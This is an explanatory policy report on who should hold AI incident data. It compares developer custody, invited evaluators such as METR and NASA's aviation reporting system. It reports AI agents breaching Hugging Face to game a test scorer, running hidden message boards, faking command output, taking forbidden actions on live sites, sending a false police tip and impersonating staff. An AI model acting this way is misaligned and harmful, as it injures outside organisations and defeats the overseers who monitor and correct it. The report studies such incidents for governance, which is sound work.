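# Who should hold confidential AI safety and incident data apart from the developers who act on it

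## What the records contain and why the holder matters

AI safety and incident data are records of how AI systems behave in tests and in use, including when a system caused harm or acted outside the limits its operator had set. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold the fullest set. They also decide whether to fix, delay or release a model and, except where a law requires a report, what to disclose. Outsiders see much less. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index on which major developers scored on average 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models after release.

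Some older industries give comparable records to a body other than the one that acts on them. For instance, NASA receives pilots' confidential safety reports on behalf of the US aviation regulator. Whether AI could use something similar depends first on what the records contain, since a leaked chat log can hurt different people than a leaked biosecurity test.

### The records

The most detailed records are the transcripts and logs of tests. A transcript shows what a tester typed and what the model answered. An agent, an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, leaves a much longer record. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists what an investigator of a compromised agent would want: message histories, tool calls, permissions, reads and writes to the agent's memory, and its exchanges with other agents. The paper cites recent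 incidents at the developers OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems, including the July 2026 breach of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

If an agent reads a customer's email, follows an instruction that an attacker hid in one message, and sends files to a stranger, an investigator needs a log of the whole sequence to find the step at which things went wrong. But that log also contains the customer's mail (privacy), the developer's prompts and software design (trade secrets), and a working attack (security). The EU AI Act's logging rules set a minimum retention period of six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone recognises an attack planted in small steps.

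Evaluation data also include results that developers never publish. One example listed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is a test of whether a model can tell someone how to obtain or synthesise a pandemic pathogen, and how much it adds to what people can do without AI. Government biosecurity staff need that result to judge the threat, but a malicious reader could use it to choose a model and decide what to ask it. Disclosure also raises a liability problem. Kolt and colleagues note that a duty to disclose safety tests may lead some developers to test less rigorously.

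Incident reports describe what happened and why. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts an episode that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. Testers had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the live State Department website and submitted the form there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none. A candid report on such an event sets out which safeguard failed, when staff noticed and what engineers knew. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would find this as useful as a safety engineer would.

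A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Near misses are worth collecting mainly because they far outnumber incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and under 1% caused major harm. Nobody has shown that AI incidents follow the same proportions.

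Users' conversations are also sensitive, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and families. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* mentions private conversations that turned up in search results. Investigators still need some users' conversations, because a harmful answer often makes sense only next to the questions that led to it.

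The last items are the names of staff who raised concerns. Microsoft's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, gives employees a reporting channel with protection from retaliation and the option of anonymity. An investigator may need an employee's name to follow up, but the employee may lose their job if a manager sees it. The law does not always protect them. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, many whistleblower protections cover reports of lawbreaking, and a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may have broken no law.

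Legislators define "incident" more narrowly than the ordinary sense used so far. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main legal texts. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" depends mostly on harm that has already occurred. California's "critical safety incident", which New York has adopted, also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke the deception and only where catastrophic risk materially rises. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of AI agents that broke their operators' rules, finds that nearly every incident it examined appears to fall outside California's definition, though it leaves the final judgement to legal analysis. US federal guidance of October 2026 is wider, but voluntary. According to Hoefer, it covers "super intelligence control incidents", in which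 an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. ("Super intelligence" is the executive branch's term for advanced AI.) A developer can therefore have a great deal of relevant evidence that no statute requires it to hand over.

### Four roles

Collecting safety data involves four roles. The reporter supplies the information, and may be an engineer, a company or a member of the public. The custodian holds the raw records, including names and other identifying details. The decision-maker can use the data to change the system, the rules or the release. The enforcer can fine, sue, prosecute or withdraw a licence.

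When an engineer at an AI company files an internal report, the engineer is the reporter and the company is both custodian and decision-maker. A state attorney general might be the enforcer. If the company must send the report to a regulator, the regulator becomes a second custodian, often with the power to change the rules and punish violations.

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) distinguish mandatory reporting, which regulations impose on organisations, from voluntary reporting and from citizen reporting by the public, journalists and watchdogs. They want all three kinds of report to go to an independent body outside the company. Developers' own monitoring misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

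### When one body fills two roles

A developer that holds the records and also decides what to do about them can delay, because no outsider knows what they contain. It also has a motive to delay, since it has a product to ship and a reputation to protect. Public evidence of such delay is limited, however. In another episode that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew, so an outside custodian that relied on the same monitoring would have waited nearly as long.

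The developer can also choose which incidents to disclose. *Deviant Machines* compares the undisclosed ones to criminology's "dark figure", the crimes missing from the official count. When the research group Transluce assembled its own dataset, it moved the earliest known agent activity back from May to March, and possibly to November 2025. This does not prove concealment, because the developers may not have noticed the earlier activity either. But a researcher who counts only disclosed cases will get the history wrong, and will know least about the cases in which safeguards worked, because companies have little reason to announce those.

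Moving the records to an enforcer would discourage reporting, because people do not volunteer mistakes to an agency that can fine them. Wei and Heim, who reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries, found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because the two goals call for opposite designs. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports, though these are stated intentions, and companies may respond differently from doctors. Regulators may also hesitate to collect reports if a large number of incidents would make their own oversight look poor.

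Yet reporting to enforcers does work in some places. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database are mandatory reports from manufacturers. They also cite a study that found mandatory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. The wording of the laws mattered a good deal, because where states exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Bommasani and colleagues warn that compliance can be low even under a mandate, as with the reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

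Fear of punishment therefore probably discourages reports of near misses most. A death tends to become known anyway, so a company takes a risk by staying silent about it, whereas only five people may know about a near miss inside a test environment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that voluntary channels suit near misses better than formal reporting does. Its members would bear the burden of a formal duty, which is a reason for some caution about its view, but *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) also suggests liability protection for firms that disclose near misses. Wei and Heim propose separate systems for learning and for accountability.

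### What distance costs

The first drawback of separating custody of the data from the decisions based on it is that the custodian may lack context. Sidhu and colleagues argue that an investigator needs the technical record and also the organisational one, which covers design changes after release, documented safeguards, and who approved what. A custodian with only the log may not know that an engineer switched off a filter the week before the incident. If someone has also removed dates and product names to protect the reporter, the custodian's analysts may be unable to tell a new fault from one the developer has already fixed.

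A custodian without authority over the model would also be slower to act, because it cannot withdraw the model itself and has to persuade somebody who can. It also needs staff who understand the records. Kolt and colleagues want a government recipient to have information security, technical competence, the authority to respond, and independence. They concede that governments would have to build this combination. Doing so would be expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate in the billions of dollars over ten years for the US cybersecurity agency to administer and review mandatory reports of cyber incidents, although they expect the benefits to exceed the cost.

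A central store would also attract thieves. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted raised concerns about both leaks and attacks on the reporting infrastructure. Theft is a particular concern for AI because an attack that works on one model often works on others, as Bommasani and colleagues note. This gives developers a strong reason to learn about each other's faults, but it also makes a collection drawn from several developers more valuable to steal than any one company's files.

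A confidential custodian can end up keeping faults from the public. Wei and Heim describe manufacturers who used protective orders and confidential settlements to hide product defects. Bommasani and colleagues favour public disclosure in many areas because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm. They would publish general facts about risks but withhold the details of a specific vulnerability until those who can fix it have been told.

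An independent custodian does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined a confidential reporting scheme modelled on aviation's.

### Protecting a person and protecting a company

Reporting systems can share information from a sensitive record without exposing its source in a few ways. If an engineer reports that monitoring software was off for three days during a test, de-identification means removing her name, her employer and any other detail that would reveal whom the record concerns. Re-identification happens when a reader works out from the remaining details that the record concerns her or her company. Aggregation means releasing only totals, rates or patterns, for example that monitoring had failed in 4 of 31 reports that year. A firewall is a rule or technical barrier that lets decision-makers see the agreed total but not the engineer's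 report.

Two further protections are legal. A safe harbour is a promise, in law or policy, that nobody will use an honest report to punish the person or company that made it. Privilege is a rule that keeps a document out of court proceedings. Neither replaces the other. A regulator's promise not to fine a company does not by itself stop an injured customer from suing. Privilege usually covers the report but not the underlying event, which a plaintiff can still try to prove from other evidence. Wei and Heim advise legislators to settle early whether courts can obtain incident reports, because firms that expect litigation may write less down.

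All these tools can shield the engineer, the company or both, but the case for each is different. The engineer fears dismissal, so hiding her name may produce a report that would otherwise not exist, and the public loses almost nothing by not knowing it. Hiding the company's name may also produce a report, because the company fears lawsuits, lost customers and rivals. But customers then cannot tell whose product has the fault, and a broad safe harbour could excuse the conduct the engineer was complaining about. Some proposals use "safe harbour" in a different sense. Bommasani and colleagues discuss one for independent researchers who test models, and distinguish it from protection for developers.

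Companies are also harder to anonymise than people because there are few frontier developers. Kolt and colleagues point out that a reader may infer which developer wrote a report from the evaluations that developer ran. They propose giving de-identified versions to other developers and outside experts, and the full version to government bodies that can keep it secure. Aggregation helps, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information even after organisations had replaced names with codes or released only combined figures.

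### Questions for any arrangement

Arrangements that look alike on paper can differ greatly in who has access to the records. The same five questions reveal the differences in aviation, medicine and AI.

1. Who has the raw records? An official custodian may hold only copies, or only what a company chose to send.
2. Who sees only a de-identified or aggregated version, and could they work out the names?
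3. What does the reporter gain? It may be immunity from a fine, or access to what others have reported. Kolt and colleagues propose the latter for AI, with safety information going only to developers that contribute their own.
4. Who can force disclosure? A promise of confidentiality is worth less if a court, a regulator or a legislature can override it.
5. Did anyone act on what they learned? This is often the hardest to answer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement under which developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, and adds that details of its implementation and use are unclear.

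## AI developers keep the records and invite outsiders in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use flaws in software, and the agents seem to have gone to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Both companies and two outside research groups have since published accounts of the breach, which show who held which records and what each holder could learn from them.

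### Who held which logs

OpenAI held transcripts of the agents' runs, including their chains of thought (the text a model writes while it reasons). It also had its own network's security logs and the contents of an internal software server where the agents had left messages for one another. Hugging Face had records of the intrusion into its systems, covering some 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to Akamai, a security company. When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, it did not know which model had attacked it or who was running the model, as Elcomsoft, a maker of forensic software, points out.

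The two sets of records also give different impressions of what the agents were trying to do. Fortune (2026) quotes one of Hugging Face's investigators, who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved with some caution. The agents' reasoning in OpenAI's transcripts shows that many of them recognised the attack was outside their task and carried on, which Hugging Face could not have learned from its own logs.

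OpenAI had warnings well before July. According to the technical report it published on 26 August, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software server. They took it offline, and the next day OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the server's maker. When cyber tests resumed on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know of the message board or understand why it mattered that the agents were communicating, according to the report. By 8 July the agents had built a new board, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging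 Face's production systems.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their records partly by luck. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI staff to suspicious activity on their network, which they did not yet link to the breach at Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while cleaning up after the breach. It had also found OpenAI's server name and the agents' outside storage account during its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the story. OpenAI published its part in the incident on 21 July.

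A custodian with both companies' logs might have made the match sooner, but only by the four days between Hugging Face's announcement and the contact that settled it. The warnings of May, June and early July are a better argument for outside access. They sat in OpenAI's records for weeks, and OpenAI now concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response. An outsider might have taken the June alert more seriously than staff who had an evaluation to finish. But the June responders understood quite well what the agents were doing and still saw no reason to intervene, and an outsider might have agreed with them.

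### What METR and Redwood Research could see

OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to assist its outside lawyers and check its main findings. Companies often conduct investigations through lawyers because legal privilege may then protect the work from disclosure in court. OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, to examine how the agents had behaved and publish the results.

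METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and one Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, their collaboration, any concealment, and (at OpenAI's request) whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour.

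They also agreed that the investigators would not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, or how well OpenAI had investigated and planned its repairs. The last exclusion matters a good deal for custody because it kept the investigators from reviewing how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings. The public's information about the decision of 27 June comes from OpenAI.

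The visitors improved the evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. To check how much this selection missed, METR drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR found three of the agents that had written them in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by whether the agent had used the message board during the period. When METR repeated its test with 100 new messages, it traced 99 to agents in the new set.

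On that basis, METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A scan of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

METR also found that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had successfully faked some of the output of its own commands, usually as a small test of the technique. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thinks the agents probably did not alter the messages, but cannot rule it out. Whoever keeps such logs therefore needs a copy that agents cannot reach, made before anyone knows of an incident.

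METR could not check several things at all. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so the investigators could not run it. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure data themselves and had to request what they wanted. They had only OpenAI's word that nothing critical was missing between 26 June and 6 July. There was also so much text that they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but is not confident it would have caught them.

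OpenAI had final control over what was published, since it could remove any non-public information. METR's private report contained over 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. In return, METR could describe the scope and terms of the work and state at the top of the report whether it knew of important cuts that the text did not describe. METR declared that it had flagged every cut that mattered to its conclusions.

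The investigators did not keep the transcripts, so anyone with a new question about them has to ask OpenAI. They write in a footnote that they could not confirm one detail because they had added it after leaving the building, and in an appendix they mention scans that they no longer recall. METR's staff also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They write that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* discusses the investigation under the heading "Scoped to fail", and says that its criticism is not of the investigators.

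One advantage of the arrangement was its speed. OpenAI let the researchers in nine days after finding its link to the breach, while its own inquiry was still running, and METR's report was public within a month. METR estimates that a full investigation, which would also trace the behaviour back to training, could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports. But METR, unlike an enforcer, could not compel OpenAI to provide anything. California's attorney general has since subpoenaed the company.

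### Disclosures that depended on the developer

Hugging Face had its own logs and had already gone public, so OpenAI could not have kept the breach quiet. Victims of other incidents in 2026 had much less information. In the table below, the Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's own report. Most of the other dates come from the press, which is weaker evidence. The Medicare figure and two of the Philadelphia dates come from *Profitable Panic*, an opinion newsletter. Dashes mark dates that these sources leave out.

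| Incident in 2026 | Event | Detection | Notice to the victim | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19 July; link to the breach found 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Three companies breached (Google's Gemini) | May | Testing firm told Google in late July | "Immediately", according to Google | By 19 September |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | — | — | 9 October, without naming the site |
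| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | — | — | After 84 days | — |

The police were notified 81 days after the Philadelphia tip, but only nine days after Anthropic noticed it. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to anyone, and the police had no reason to suspect an AI model. For the Medicare portal, where an OpenAI agent opened non-public files, nobody can separate the time before detection from the time after it without a date of detection. The 84 days in that case might mean that OpenAI looked too rarely, or that it knew and waited. An outside custodian could tell which if developers sent it a dated entry when they first noticed an incident, even if it saw nothing else.

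The developer also decides how much to reveal about the victim. Anthropic described its agents' visa applications in a blog post that did not name the websites. By the next day, The New York Times had identified the victim as the State Department, citing two sources with knowledge of the incidents (quoted in Willison, 2026). Leaving out a victim's name can be a courtesy, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check the developer's account against the victim's.

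Another holder in the Gemini case was Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests models for several developers. It was running a security evaluation for Google when the model got into the systems of three companies. Irregular said that this was the "same issue" that had affected its tests of other developers' models, and that it notified all relevant labs in late July, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. A contractor with several clients could thus recognize a shared fault that each client might have thought was its own, which is much of what people hope for from a shared custodian. But Irregular worked for the developers, and 444's *Kiderült, hogy a Google AI-ja feltörte három cég rendszerét* (2026) notes that the public was not told in July, when the labs were. Google confirmed the breaches about seven weeks later.

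Anthropic found some of its incidents only because a competitor had disclosed one. According to *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI's announcement and found evidence, already in its logs, that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

### When a second party has evidence

Outsiders sometimes find evidence of an incident without being invited in. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports that researchers came across about 18,000 posts on a little-used public wiki, from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were sharing answers to a task. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages and published the data. They believe OpenAI staff had discovered the activity and probably stopped it. Reuters called the case previously undisclosed, and Willison asks whether OpenAI had tried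 to cover it up. The posts don't show whether it had, or why the agents acted as they did, since the chains of thought remain inside OpenAI, as the researchers point out.

A tester with its own logs and monitoring is in a stronger position because it does not have to wait for a developer to investigate. On 28 July the security team of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cyber test. AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, then examined all 122 runs of the test and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of them.

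Two research organisations have published separate accounts of an incident in October 2026. Trajectory Labs, which studies AI safety, was testing how agents behave when their task is impossible. It asked agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon for the official answers to nonexistent FrontierMath problems and told them never to give up. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. On 20 October, about 40 of the agents started probing Epoch's live website for passwords and private files. Epoch noticed the traffic and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. Within three hours, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, Epoch had logged 36,411 requests to a decoy address and 487 messages, some from agents that claimed to be Epoch employees. Trajectory Labs discovered what had happened when it read its transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning.

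Epoch's logs recorded what reached its site and when. Trajectory Labs had the instructions, the agents' reasoning and the name of the model. Each could check the other on the sequence of events, but Trajectory Labs is the only source for the model's name. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* stresses that Epoch has said it could not verify the name. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs also admitted running the experiment without Epoch's permission. It would have been hard for Trajectory Labs to leave that out when Epoch was publishing too.

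The two organisations moved the experiment to a copy of the site, but on 23 October some agents found their way back to the real one. From 26 October Epoch agreed to further tests, and on 2 November, within two weeks of the agents' return, Trajectory Labs, which ran them, suspended all its safety tests, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*. Google, which can change the model, knows about the findings, but Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* says it is unclear whether it has improved its safeguards. It would be rash to expect the same candour from two competing companies, because neither Epoch nor Trajectory Labs was selling the model and Epoch had suffered little harm.

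### Evaluators inside the company

METR arrived at OpenAI two weeks after the attack ended. An evaluator already working there might have seen the 27 June alert that day. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

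A pledge of this kind does not by itself settle what evaluators may see, keep or publish, and those terms matter more than the desk. An evaluator who must request each log will learn mostly about incidents the developer already knows of. One who may keep no copies cannot return to the evidence after the contract ends, which was METR's position in August. One who needs permission to publish can warn only the developer, and in June the developer already had the warning. Either company could also change the terms or end the arrangement, because no law requires it to keep the promise.

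Developers had allowed outsiders a fair amount of access before September. In February and March, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave METR the use of their most capable internal models and a range of non-public information, according to the event page for Trajectory Labs' *Could Frontier Labs' Internal Agents Already Go Rogue?*. METR was studying whether a company's own agents could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes two incidents that companies in this assessment shared anonymously. METR acted as a custodian on a small scale, since it could describe an incident without naming the company. But with only four participating companies, a reader who guesses at random is right one time in four, and any detail about the model improves the odds. The list also includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 of them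 from Anthropic's reports on its own models, so a reader who used it to rank the companies would penalise the one that had published most.

In *AI #192*, thezvi lists an exercise since the pledge in which METR attacked OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents to look for gaps, and comments that more work remains. METR already did this kind of work by invitation, so the exercise is weak evidence that the pledge has changed anything. Embedding would also be expensive if the evaluators read the records properly. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face breach used roughly $400,000 worth of computing in six days on that one incident.

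### Barriers between colleagues

A company can also keep its own staff from reading raw records. Anthropic described an early system for this, Clio, in December 2024. Clio has a model summarise each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then discards groups that draw on too few users and checks the rest for identifying details. An analyst might learn what share of conversations are about debugging websites without opening any of them. Anthropic has since used the method for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with its models. OpenAI and outside economists took a similar approach in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), using automated classifiers to label the messages so that no researcher had to read them.

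The barrier restrains analysts more than it restrains the company. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of spam accounts and then removed them, so authorised staff could evidently trace a pattern back to the accounts behind it. Courts can also compel disclosure. In the New York Times's copyright suit, a US judge ordered OpenAI in 2025 to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, despite the company's objection that this would intrude on users' privacy.

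Clusters would also be a poor way to find incidents. Dropping small groups protects a user with an unusual problem, but it could hide a rare failure. About 1,200 agents writing on one message board might show up as a group, but the single run that sent the tip to Philadelphia probably would not.

Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy let employees report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Microsoft also offers anonymous reporting. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law has required large developers to let staff who work on catastrophic risks report dangers anonymously. The developer must update the reporter each month on any investigation and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director the report accuses.

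A reporting channel protects a complainant's identity better if it never takes their name. If a compliance officer stores the name, the company's lawyers or a court may be able to obtain it later. Managers can still guess who wrote an anonymous complaint. Suppose an engineer had complained about the 27 June decision to let the ExploitGym run continue. Only the people who handled that alert, and perhaps a few colleagues, would have known enough to write the complaint, and their manager would have had the on-call rota.

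## NASA holds pilots' reports for the aviation regulator

A company's internal reporting system can alert its own staff to a danger while other companies remain exposed to it. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew, approaching Dulles airport near Washington at night, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. The pilots discovered the mistake after landing and reported it to United's new safety programme, which warned all the airline's pilots. On 1 December, six weeks after the near miss, the crew of TWA flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper from the early 2000s that makes the case for confidential reporting, United had no way at the time to share its warning with other airlines.

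The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the space agency NASA has run since 1976, as custodian, for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The FAA pays for the system. It is both a decision-maker and the enforcer, because it can change procedures in response to reports and can also fine pilots and suspend their licences.

### Why the FAA gave up custody

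The FAA first tried to collect the reports itself. Its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975) covered incidents after 30 April of that year. If anyone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the FAA would waive disciplinary action against everybody involved, except in cases of accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But the reports went to a study group at FAA headquarters, and the agency would protect a reporter's name only on written request and only as far as the law allowed. The form had a box to tick for anonymity, with the reporter's signature below it.

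The FAA acknowledged in the same circular that people were not reporting incidents because they feared enforcement, and that the reports it did get sometimes lacked useful information. It had found in an earlier programme on near mid-air collisions that people's willingness to report depended largely on whether it could keep their names secret.

The pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, was sceptical and wanted a third party to process the reports, according to the FAA's chronology, reproduced in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007). William Reynard, who later directed ASRS, recalls in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that misgivings about the regulator's role soon became obvious, even though the FAA had promised not to use the information against those who supplied it. On 15 August 1975 the FAA signed an agreement with NASA, which had no power to punish anyone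 and wanted the data for its research on human error. The chronology's entry for that day, quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008), attributes the agreement to fears that the FAA's programme "would not provide genuine immunity". NASA started taking reports on 15 April 1976.

None of these accounts describes the FAA punishing someone for an honest report. The pilots seem to have objected because the agency would already have their names if it ever decided to punish people for such reports.

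### What happens to a report

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's licence, describes his own report. While flying in California, he briefly entered a corner of Class B airspace, the controlled zone around a busy airport. The controller had told him to remain clear of it, but another radio call drowned out the important words, and he thought he had been cleared to enter.

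A pilot in his position today fills in a NASA form, online or on paper. Controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators have their own versions. Reporters give their name and contact details on an identification strip at the top of the form and describe the event in the rest.

Two analysts screen each report for crimes and accidents within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA refers reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. It leaves the names on the reports it refers. ASRS would therefore have protected the United crew of October 1974, but not a pilot of TWA 514, had one survived.

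If something is unclear, an analyst can phone the reporter. In Accascina's case, an analyst might ask which words he heard and whether he read the clearance back to the controller. Reynard thought these calls both filled gaps and built trust. After the call, or once the analyst decides none is needed, NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the pilot without keeping a copy. This gives the pilot proof of filing and leaves NASA without the pilot's name.

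The analysts also replace the names of other people, companies and aircraft with substitutes. They combine reports of the same event into one record, code the causes and the actions that prevented an accident, and pass the record to a second reviewer. NASA then destroys the original reports. It keeps a broad classification of every report, but only about 7% reach the public database, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

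NASA therefore holds the raw record only very briefly. A court could not get a reporter's name from it a year later, because the name would be gone. The drawback is that nobody can go back to the reporter with a new question. METR's investigators had a similar difficulty with OpenAI's transcripts after leaving the building. ASRS analysts are also not allowed to check a story with anyone else, so Accascina's controller could have given another version only by filing a report too.

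The staff are also independent. A contractor employs them, and NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. Many are retired pilots, controllers and mechanics, who can recognise a hazard even in a short, badly written report.

When a report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever has the authority to fix it, but NASA cannot order a repair. In 2023, after an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport replied that it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway. After another alert that year, the FAA found that two of its charts showed aircraft circling in different directions at the same holding point, and promised to correct them by October. NASA and the FAA discuss selected alerts in a monthly call.

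### What the FAA promises

The FAA makes two promises to people who file reports. The first is that it will not use the reports against them. Since 1979, section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations has barred the agency from using ASRS reports, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action, except where they concern crimes or accidents. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the current circular, this rule covers actions under part 91, the part of the regulations that contains it. For other enforcement actions, people who file reports depend on the same promise in the circular, which does not have the force of law.

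The second promise is to waive the penalty. It matters when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, for instance from a controller who watched Accascina's aircraft on radar. The agency may then investigate and find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked the necessary qualification or competence.
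3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
4. The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known of it.

The returned strip serves as the proof. The pilot chooses whether to show it, and the FAA still does not see the account of what happened. But the finding of a violation stands, and on the circular's wording it would count against the pilot under the third condition for the next five years. (Air traffic controllers have a separate scheme for penalties.)

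The FAA narrowed the waiver of penalties in July 1979 after a dispute over whether reporters should have it at all. Reynard believed that keeping the original version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system. He also thought that a reporting system could conceivably succeed without a waiver, but not without a ban on using the reports. NASA has stayed out of the argument about penalties because it has no power to impose or forgive them.

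Both promises bind only the FAA. The reporter's main protection against a private lawsuit is that NASA no longer knows who they are. While NASA still has the identification strip, it refuses requests for names under two exemptions in the freedom of information law, one for internal deliberations and one for personal privacy.

### Volume, and the record on breaches

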